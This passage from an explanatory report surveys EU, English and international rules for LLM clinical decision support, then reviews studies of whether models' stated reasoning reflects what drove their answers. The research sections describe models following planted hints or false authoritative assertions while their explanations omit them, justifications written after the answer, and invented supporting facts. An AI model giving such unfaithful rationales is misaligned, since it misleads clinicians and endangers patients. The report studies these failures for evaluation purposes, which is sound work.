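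Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions that affect them, but only for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The right does not cover a system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Annex III does include emergency patient triage, so a triage product could be high-risk on both grounds.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

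The AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices do not yet apply. The EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament endorsed the package on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The AI Act dates below come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

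| Duty | Position for an LLM decision support device in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| MDR: safety, clinical evaluation, assessment by a notified body, monitoring after sale | In force since 26 May 2021 |
| AI Act: prohibited practices | In force since 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; they fall on the model's developer |
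| AI Act: telling users that they are dealing with an AI, and marking generated content | In force since 2 August 2026; some systems already on sale had until 2 December to mark content |
| AI Act: high-risk duties, including Articles 13 to 15 | From 2 August 2028 for devices; from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

An EU hospital buying such a system today can therefore rely on the MDR but cannot yet demand compliance with Article 13. Some products may remain exempt for longer, because the original Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their design later changed significantly.

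Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A product that complies with a harmonised standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the European Parliament briefing lists the rest as still in development. Until the remaining standards appear, manufacturers and notified bodies have no agreed test for "sufficiently transparent".

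It is also uncertain whether Articles 13 to 15, in their present form, will ever apply to devices. According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), Parliament proposed in March 2026 to move the device laws to another part of the Act's Annex I. Under the original Act, products in that part are exempt from most of the Act's direct duties, and the EU is left to build the requirements into product law later. The political agreement in May kept AI medical devices in the high-risk group, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). But the European Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to reform the MDR would make the device rules the primary framework if adopted, though it changes no duties until then.

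Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only delayed the Act's excessive requirements for high-risk systems, not fixed them. For decision support, the dispute over such requirements is more likely to continue in the device reform.

### Clinical safety standards in the English NHS

England also regulates the same software through two clinical risk management standards, which apply whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the health organisations that deploy them. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* confirms that compliance is mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before any hospital used an LLM.

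DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to define what the system is for and identify how it could harm patients. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates the severity and likelihood of harm, decides whether the risk is acceptable, adds controls where it is not, and assesses the risk that remains. It records all this in a hazard log. A clinical safety case report must then present a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

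The manufacturer must also appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management who oversees the work and approves the safety documents.

DCB0160 requires the health organisation to carry out a similar exercise for its own setting, starting from the manufacturer's documents. Local choices can create hazards that the manufacturer never sees. If the hospital itself had set the 30-day limit that hid the creatinine result in the apixaban case, the hazard would belong in the hospital's log.

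NHS England expects suppliers' documents to support this second assessment. Its requirements for suppliers, *Clinical Safety*, call for a hazard log that is "well-structured, clear, and complete" and follows each hazard from detection to monitoring. Here too, the completeness requirement applies to the safety documents. Neither DCB standard specifies what a recommendation on a clinician's screen must contain.

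Because the standards prescribe a process, safety officers can use them to record hazards that the drafters did not foresee. For example, an officer could log "the rationale cites kidney function but the model did not use it" as a possible cause of harm and ask for test evidence. A later section works through such a log. However, someone who has never heard of unfaithful explanations could omit this entry, and no clause in either standard would reveal the omission.

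NHS England is revising both standards. It consulted on them from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. According to SCSC, a professional club for safety-critical systems, the review is meant to take account of AI, interconnected systems and new ways of sharing data. The 2018 versions apply until new ones replace them.

In *DCB0129 DCB0160 version 2*, 8fold Governance, a consultancy that prepares these documents, points out that DCB0129 derives from an earlier edition of ISO 14971, yet many safety officers treat the two as separate or even contradictory. As a result, manufacturers that already comply with the international standard do much of the work twice. The firm proposes using the manufacturer's existing risk file as the core of a DCB0129 submission, with a short annex for British requirements.

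### The medicines regulator and its commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In Great Britain it applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU law that the MDR replaced and have no equivalent of Rule 11. As a result, a manufacturer can often place decision support software in class I and register it by self-declaration, whereas the same product would need assessment by a notified body in the EU.

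The UK's Regulatory Horizons Council, a government advisory body, recommended that manufacturers disclose how far the basis of an AI device's outputs "is interpretable and can be interrogated". The MHRA accepted this in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. The recommendation is only for disclosure, so a manufacturer could follow it by stating that users cannot interrogate the basis of the outputs. That statement would still be more useful to a hospital than a fluent rationale with no warning.

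In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Respondents were self-selected, so the figure does not measure opinion across the health service.

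The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they include staged authorisation, in which a new model would first be used under close supervision and then be authorised more fully if it performed well. The MHRA compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's life, searchable public information on safety, and stronger enforcement powers. Neil Lawrence, who chaired its technology working group, said that regulation has to be honest about uncertainty so that clinicians can judge when to question an output.

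HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports several recommendations that affect decision support more specifically. The Commission thinks some self-declared class I software may need more oversight before deployment. It also wants better transparency for device users, and contracts that divide risk controls between manufacturer and provider, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A hospital could use such a contract to make the manufacturer responsible for testing whether explanations are faithful.

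The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not itself change the law. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches on real products. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

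The MHRA does not regulate some LLM products as medical devices. HTN reports that the MHRA's recent guidance on ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and writes notes, confirms this for some products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. But a summary that omits a kidney result could mislead any decision support system that later reads it. In England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 cover this hazard.

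### Standards for risk, software and usability

Three international standards supply much of the method behind these rules. They are voluntary, but regulators widely treat them as the state of the art, and the EU has listed the European edition of ISO 14971 as a harmonised standard for the MDR.

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards from intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate the risks, compare them with criteria set beforehand, control them and keep collecting information after sale. The standard lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable, but it ranks the types of control. Safe design comes first, then protective measures in the device, then safety information and training for users.

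In the apixaban example, having ordinary code apply the dosing rule is safe design. Blocking a recommendation when creatinine is missing is a protective measure. A message telling the doctor to check kidney function is safety information. A rationale shown in the hope that the doctor will spot a mistake is, in effect, also safety information.

ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that their controls work. A manufacturer that claims doctors will catch wrong doses by reading the rationale therefore needs evidence that the rationale exposes wrong doses and that doctors notice them. An unfaithful rationale could make the control fail in exactly the cases it was meant for. The standard does not mention faithfulness, but a strict reviewer could raise it on these grounds. *BS/AAMI 34971* (2023), a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, supports the reviewer's case by naming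 overtrust in the system as a concern.

IEC 62304 covers planning, requirements, design, testing, maintenance, version control and problem resolution across the software life cycle. How much work it requires depends on whether a failure could cause no injury (class A), a non-serious injury (class B), or death or serious injury (class C). Software for apixaban dosing would start in class C, though controls outside the software can lower the class.

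The standard has a category for "software of unknown provenance", meaning components that someone else developed for general use or without adequate development records. A bought-in LLM fits this description well. The manufacturer must specify what it needs the component to do, identify the exact version, and review the supplier's published list of known faults where a fault could contribute to a hazard. The manufacturer does not have to obtain the component's training history. This approach suits a database library with a numbered list of bugs better than an LLM, which can give a wrong dose even when its code has no defects.

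IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, requires the manufacturer to describe the users and their working conditions, identify the errors they might make, and test the interface with representative users, first to improve the design and then to show that people can use it safely. The displayed rationale is part of that interface, so a good final test would include wrong recommendations with persuasive explanations and give participants only as much time as they have in clinic. The standard does not prescribe those scenarios, and a manufacturer that tests only correct recommendations may learn little about automation bias.

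### WHO guidance and good machine learning practice

The World Health Organization (WHO) addresses the problems of LLMs more directly. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multimodal models, which can accept several types of input, such as text and images, and produce several types of output. WHO warned that these models can produce "false, inaccurate, biased, or incomplete statements" and that clinicians may overlook errors through automation bias.

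The guidance has more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and healthcare providers. WHO asks developers to design models for well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy and reliability, and to involve clinicians and patients early. It asks governments to require independent post-release audits of models deployed on a large scale, with published results broken down by type of user. WHO also repeats a principle from its 2021 guidance, that AI should be "intelligible or understandable" to professionals, patients and regulators. A plausible rationale can meet this principle even if it does not reflect how the model reached its output.

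In 2021, FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten principles for good machine learning practice in medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national agencies coordinate, issued its own version in January 2025. The principles require test data to be independent of training data, patients in the data to represent those who will use the device, and monitoring to continue after deployment. Another principle focuses on how the human and the AI perform together. For an LLM, that means measuring both the model's answers and the decisions doctors make after reading an explanation.

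On transparency, the 2021 principles recommend that developers tell users "the basis for decision-making when available". An LLM vendor might conclude that the basis is unavailable and leave it out, or might present the model's rationale as the basis without checking it. Presenting an unchecked rationale could mislead users more than leaving the basis out, even though it looks more transparent.

### The instruments compared

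In this table, "silent" means the instrument neither requires nor recommends anything on the point. Entries indicate where a provision applies to the manual or the safety documents and not to individual recommendations.

| Instrument | Transparency | Completeness | Truthfulness | Binding? | Faithfulness | Training objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support guidance | Clinician can independently review the basis | Inputs "do not omit material information" | Medical sources independently verified as accurate | Statute yes, guidance no | Silent | Silent |
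| EU MDR | Instructions give limits and residual risks | Labelling and advertising: no "failing to inform the user" of a likely risk | Labelling and advertising must not "mislead the user" | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | "Sufficiently transparent" to interpret output | Manual: "complete" | Manual: "correct"; system: "appropriate level of accuracy" | Yes, for devices from August 2028 | Silent | Technical file: "what the system is designed to optimise for" |
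| DCB0129 | Safety case: "comprehensible" | Hazard log covers identified hazards | Safety case: "valid" | Yes, in England | Silent | Silent |
| DCB0160 | Safety case for the local setting | Hazard log covers local hazards | Safety case: "valid" | Yes, in England | Silent | Silent |
| UK device regulations and MHRA policy | Disclose how far the basis "is interpretable" | Instructions: warnings and precautions | Device performs as the manufacturer intends | Regulations yes, policy no | Silent | Silent |
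| ISO 14971 | Disclose significant residual risks | Risk file covers foreseeable hazards | Silent on outputs; controls must work | Voluntary | Silent | Silent |
| IEC 62304 | Silent on outputs | Silent on outputs | Silent on outputs; software must meet its specification | Voluntary | Silent | Silent |
| IEC 62366-1 | Users can operate the interface safely | Silent on outputs | Silent on outputs | Voluntary | Silent | Silent |
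| WHO guidance | "Intelligible or understandable" | Warns of "incomplete statements" | Warns of "false, inaccurate" statements | No | Silent | Silent |
| Good machine learning practice | "The basis for decision-making when available" | Users receive essential information about the device | Testing under clinically relevant conditions | No | Silent | Silent |

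## Experiments that test whether the stated reasoning drives the answer

None of the laws, guidance or standards above includes a test of faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers have developed such tests. They let a model answer a question, change one thing, run the model again and compare the answers and explanations. What they change depends on what they want to know:

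- Deleting or altering a fact in the question shows whether the answer depends on that fact.
- Deleting or corrupting a step in the chain of thought shows whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.
- Adding a misleading hint shows whether the model follows it and whether the explanation mentions it.

A hospital could test a commercial product by editing questions and planting hints in them, without access to the model's internals. Editing the chain of thought is harder because many vendors do not show it in full.

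Most of these methods come from research outside medicine. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues edited chains of thought to see whether the answers changed, and Turpin and colleagues showed that explanations can leave out a cue that influenced the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models often disclosed such cues less than 20% of the time. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, review this work and note that researchers still disagree about whether reasoning that omits such a cue can be faithful.

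### Deleting the facts that a model cites

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, by Bolla and colleagues, applied a deletion test to six models and 150 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B and the much smaller OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts in support. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score (CFS) is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

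CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| ÷ |C|

Here q is the question, m the model, C the set of cited concepts and A the model's answer. The average was 0.233, so removing a cited concept changed the answer a little less than a quarter of the time. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest score, 0.13, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 0.33.

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single overriding great vessel at the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini had to choose what further evaluation would probably find. It chose option A, low parathyroid hormone, and gave as its reason that the child has DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can impair the parathyroid glands.

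| Concept cited | Does the case description contain it? | Answer after removal | Counted as causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes | Unchanged | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes | Changed to B | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | No | Changed | Yes |

The score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, but two of the three "causal" concepts are doubtful. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the question, so deleting it changes nothing, and the new answer probably came from random variation between runs. Hypoparathyroidism appears only indirectly, in the wording of option A, and deleting it there would remove the answer, not the evidence for it. If only the concepts in the case description count, the score is one out of three.

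Random variation could affect results throughout the study. When the researchers asked each question ten times, at a setting that allows the output to vary, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%, and GPT-4o-mini's was 92%. A model with 92% consistency would give different answers in roughly 8 to 15% of pairs of runs on an unedited question. GPT-4o-mini's CFS was 0.25, so if the deletion runs used the same setting, chance could account for a third of it or more. The paper reports no control measuring how often the answer changed when nothing was deleted.

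The same caution applies to another of its findings, that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Two runs of the same model shared only about 3 to 13% of their concepts, so the low overlap between models may reflect differences in wording as much as differences in reasoning.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 MedQA questions. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time. This design avoids the DiGeorge problem because the deleted words are always in the question. Their measure, causal density, is the proportion of steps for which the deletion changed the answer, averaged over the questions. It was about 0.10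 for all three models.

Afolabi and colleagues also compared how often deleting a step changed a right answer to a wrong one with how often it corrected a wrong one. The correction rate was higher for every model, which they interpret as a sign that the steps were often not the real basis for the answer. But ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only the 8 questions out of 100 that it got wrong, and the deletions slightly lowered its overall accuracy. The researchers call the comparison likely evidence of unfaithfulness, not definitive proof. They also describe single-step deletion as a lower bound on causal influence, because it misses interactions between steps.

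### When several facts each point to the same answer

Deleting findings one at a time can seriously understate the model's use of them. Suppose a patient has two findings, either of which is enough for the diagnosis. Deleting either one leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and the model scores zero even though it used both.

The two-out-of-three rule on the US apixaban label shows how much this can distort a score. The invented patient qualifies for the lower dose by age and creatinine but, at 70 kg, not by weight. A second invented patient is identical but weighs 58 kg, so he meets all three criteria. A hypothetical system cites age, weight and creatinine for both men and treats a deleted value as a criterion not met.

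| Deleted from the record | 70 kg, system applies the rule | 58 kg, system applies the rule | 58 kg, system copies an old letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Age | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Weight | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Creatinine | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Any two of the three | 5 mg | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Score from single deletions | 2 out of 3 | 0 out of 3 | 0 out of 3 |

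A system that follows the label perfectly scores 0.67 for the heavier man and zero for the lighter man, even though the lighter man has a stronger case for the lower dose. A system that ignores all three facts and copies the dose from a letter also scores zero. Deleting two facts at once distinguishes the two systems.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports a "correctness paradox", in which average CFS was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard. The paper attributes the paradox to models taking shortcuts on familiar questions and justifying the answers afterwards. Redundancy could also explain it, because exam questions often contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and easy questions probably contain more of them.

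Random variation would produce the same pattern, because a model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to change it on any rerun. MedGemma's CFS reached 0.90 on questions where its consistency was below 70%. It seems unlikely that the model reasoned most faithfully on the questions it answered least consistently.

Deleting all the relevant facts together could help separate these explanations. The answer should change if redundancy is responsible, but stay the same if the model relies on a memorised shortcut. If random variation is responsible, rerunning the unedited question should change the answer about as often as a single deletion does. Neither study ran these checks, although both propose deleting several items at once as future work. Until someone runs them, the 23% and 10% figures show only how often a single deletion changes the answer, not how many of the cited facts the models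 used.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted sentences from the chain of thought and called the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". They argue that redundancy cannot explain very low necessity, but their argument reverses an inequality. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when judging whether film reviews were positive, from which they infer at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But necessity ≤ 1/k means k ≤ 1/necessity, so 1,000 is the maximum, not the minimum. Two complete routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

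One of their own experiments gives redundancy some support, because individual reasoning steps mattered more when the cues conflicted. In artificial tasks with a single clear cue, deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2's 8% of the time. With conflicting cues, such as a review that praises the story and criticises the acting, the figures rose to 35% and 28%. The clinical equivalent would be a patient whose symptoms suggest one diagnosis and whose blood tests suggest another.

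### Editing the question and the chain of thought

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They used 30 types of edit, 17 to the chain of thought and 13 to the question. Some question edits changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report") or reversed a description of severity. For these edits, the researchers recorded whether the new chain of thought mentioned the change and whether the answer changed.

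The chain-decoupling rate is the proportion of edits for which neither happened. It was 72.9% across 10,615 edited questions:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Because the first count relied on particular words, they had another model judge whether the reasoning used the edit in any wording. The rate changed little, to 74.3%.

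Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, which is why the measure also includes the text. But the finding also weakens the measure, because a faithful explanation need not mention a patient's age if it has no bearing on the answer. The rate cannot show whether a model missed the new age or read it and judged it irrelevant. An edit that should change the answer, such as lowering the invented patient's creatinine to 0.9 mg/dL, is more informative because only one response is right.

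Xu and colleagues recognise that a model may absorb an edit without mentioning it, and they rely on two further tests. In one, they truncated, reordered or altered the chain of thought and had the model continue from there. The median effect on accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. But the models could still see the question, so they could have worked out the answer afresh.

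In the other test, they asked for the answer without any reasoning. Across nine open models, the median difference in accuracy with and without reasoning was only 0.4 points. But three models did much worse when they reasoned first. Meditron-7B lost 15.4 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 and Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on a larger scale. Of 95 models tested on 87 tasks that use real clinical text, 82 had lower average scores when asked to reason step by step. Stronger models lost less, with GPT-4o down 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 down 2.1.

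In many of these models, the written reasoning probably affects the answer but does not reliably improve it. Text with no influence on the answer could not cause these losses, unless the longer output led to more formatting errors.

Xu and colleagues call a chain of thought "decorative" if it does not drive the final answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what drove the answer. They do not claim to have shown unfaithfulness. A decorative explanation could still help a doctor check the answer.

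The clinicians also assessed 75 cases in which an edit had changed the answer. One judged 17.3% of the changes harmful and the other 33.3%, and they agreed on 10 cases (13.3%). In one example, a change to the patient's demographic details turned an urgent, sepsis-like presentation into a non-urgent one.

The 72.9% figure covers only the 11 open models, most of them small and from 2023 or 2024. The researchers could not calculate the rate for the three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5) because they had kept those models' answers to the edited questions but not their reasoning.

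### Misleading hints and false evidence

Planting a hint largely avoids the redundancy problem. If adding one sentence changes a model's answer from right to wrong, researchers know what caused the change and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to their 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases but still followed it about as often as the other two models did.

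A less obvious cue, worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, hardly affected the models. They wrongly chose B only 1 to 2% of the time.

An explicit hint is an artificial test, partly because developers train these models to follow instructions. Linzmayer and Elhadad used text closer to what a patient's record might contain. They added either a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong answer or a bare assertion that this answer was correct to 8,627 medical questions. For 1,153 of these questions, they checked whether the final response mentioned the added sentence.

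| Model | Chose the wrong answer: false evidence | Chose the wrong answer: bare assertion | Response silent about the evidence | Response silent about the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14-billion-parameter version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion influenced every model more than the false evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 points, but one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. The dose in an old discharge letter is a similar cue because it gives a conclusion from an apparently authoritative source without the reasoning behind it.

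DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the two models that expose their full reasoning, mentioned the added sentence in 81 to 98% of their chains of thought, much more often than in their responses. This is some of the best evidence that a medical chain of thought can reveal what influenced an answer. OpenAI does not show users GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for that model.

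Linzmayer and Elhadad then examined 40 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 had reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each chain off at regular points, placed the opening part under the original question without the cue, and let the model finish 30 times. Any remaining pull towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning text. The wrong answer became more likely than not about a third of the way through when the cue had been false evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion. However, the researchers had no matched set of normal chains to show when a model usually settles on an answer. In these cases the written reasoning did drive the answer, but it was an incomplete account because it left out the cue that had shaped it.

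They also used a smaller model to detect signs of outside influence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal outputs, it caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's steered answers when it read the chain of thought. When it read only the final responses, it caught no more than 32% for any of the three models. The researchers wrote the smaller model's instructions after studying the same data, so these rates may be lower on new cases. Even so, a vendor that shows only a short rationale removes much of what a checker could use.

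An answer can be unsafe even when the model discloses what it relied on. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the real treatments in clinical trial evidence with invented words or toxic substances, then gave the evidence to leading models. The models overwhelmingly accepted it and answered confidently. An explanation that cites such a trial may accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even if following the advice could kill someone.

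Reading the output is a poor substitute for these tests. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three commercial models' replies to 30 patient questions from an online forum. The physicians scored ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and judgement of urgency, while the laypeople saw little difference between the models. The physicians flagged made-up facts in less than 1% of replies, yet the same models followed most of the wrong hints. None of the raters saw how a reply changed when the question changed, so their scores measure quality and plausibility, not faithfulness.

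### Newer models and signs of faithful reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models, including several from 2026, on up to six tasks, one of which was MedQA. Across 486 medical questions, deleting a single reasoning step changed the answer less than 2% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 48% for the reasoning version of xAI's Grok-4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 62% of the medical questions with a single letter, which left no reasoning to test.

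The paper presents o4-mini as an example of genuine reasoning because 74 to 88% of its steps were necessary on the five non-medical tasks. But its film-review results suggest a measurement problem. That task has only two possible answers, so guessing would match the original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when it saw just one of its own steps. Most likely, it often gave no usable answer and the scoring counted this as a change.

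Research on mathematics casts more doubt on single-step deletion. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of steps could be removed individually without changing the answer, for every model and at every level of difficulty. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. Basu and Chakraborty, however, report that 91 to 93% of steps were necessary when smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 solved simpler mathematics problems. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the problems and on how researchers obtain an answer from the remaining steps.

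Prompt instructions do not seem to help much. Xu and colleagues told two models that their answer must follow from the steps they had written, and the scores barely changed. Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary. It wrote more steps, but the share that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Changing the training might do more, and a later section covers those experiments.

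*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a study of real hospital patients, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It scored the diagnoses and clinical reasoning of ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, across 3,033 case-model pairs. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85, which, according to the paper, rules out superficial pattern matching.

The correlation shows that models with the right diagnosis usually gave good reasons for it, which is useful to a doctor who checks them. But a model that chose the diagnosis first and then wrote a justification to fit would produce the same correlation. The researchers would have had to change the cases to tell whether the reasoning led to the diagnosis.

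The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.4, date from early 2026, and developers have since replaced them. Larger and newer models do not all behave alike in these tests, so a hospital cannot infer a current product's faithfulness from an older model's score. The tests are cheap enough to repeat. Basu and Chakraborty put the cost of theirs at one or two dollars per model for each task.

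### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that, on questions outside medicine, the final answer could often be read from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activations to favour a different answer made the model change its answer, and it sometimes invented facts to support the new one. In other cases, the conclusion did not follow from the reasons given. This is direct evidence that a model can settle on an answer before writing its justification, but it does not show how often this happens with clinical questions.

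In the most detailed medical study of this kind, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) studied 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a main diagnosis in one of 17 broad groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler features, to look for features that distinguished each group. They found such features in all 11 open models they examined, including two versions of MedGemma. The features responded strongly to full clinical notes and hardly at all to text about geography or sport.

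The researchers tested whether the models used these features by strengthening the ones for the correct group while a model classified a note. The probability of the correct answer rose by 4.1 to 7.8 percentage points in the five Qwen-family models, but by only 0.1 to 1.9 points in the six Gemma-family models. For the smaller MedGemma, random changes of the same size worked slightly better. When three models wrote a diagnosis in their own words, strengthening the features added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases.

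The experiment supports the view that some models rely at least slightly on internal representations of disease groups. It does not test whether their explanations are faithful, because the researchers did not compare the features with the reasons the models gave. A model could represent "circulatory disease" correctly and still cite a blood result that did not affect its answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also asked a senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student to compare pairs of answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The raters preferred the answer with stronger activation of the relevant features in 56% of comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The figure rose to 76% for the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activation. Two raters and one specialty are too few to support using activations as a general measure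 of quality.

Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe sparse autoencoders as a way to audit a model after training. For example, an audit might show whether a model that recommended an unsafe drug had represented the patient's allergy internally. They warn against treating the features as a faithful reconstruction of the model's reasoning. Each autoencoder covers only one layer of the network and typically costs $1,000 to $4,000 to train, and physicians may label the same feature differently, for example as "myocardial infarction" or "unstable angina". The method also needs access to the model's activations, which a hospital does not have if its product runs on a closed commercial model.

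## Benchmarks that score completeness, accuracy and handling of uncertainty

Benchmarks give every model the same cases and score the responses. Unlike tests of faithfulness, they do not change a case to find out what drove the answer. They can measure completeness, accuracy and the handling of uncertainty, which are all among the ten elements that FDA might ask developers to benchmark.

For years the usual benchmark was a multiple-choice exam such as MedQA. Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA and later models have scored higher, as Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) note in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Scores that high make it hard to tell models apart, and doctors in clinic have no list of options to choose from. Researchers have therefore turned to open-ended questions, which they grade against a rubric that lists the criteria for a good response.

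### How a rubric produces a score

Clinicians write a case and list what a good response should contain. They give each criterion a weight for its importance, and in some benchmarks harmful content earns negative points. A judge, either a clinician or another LLM, then marks each criterion as met or not met. The basic score is

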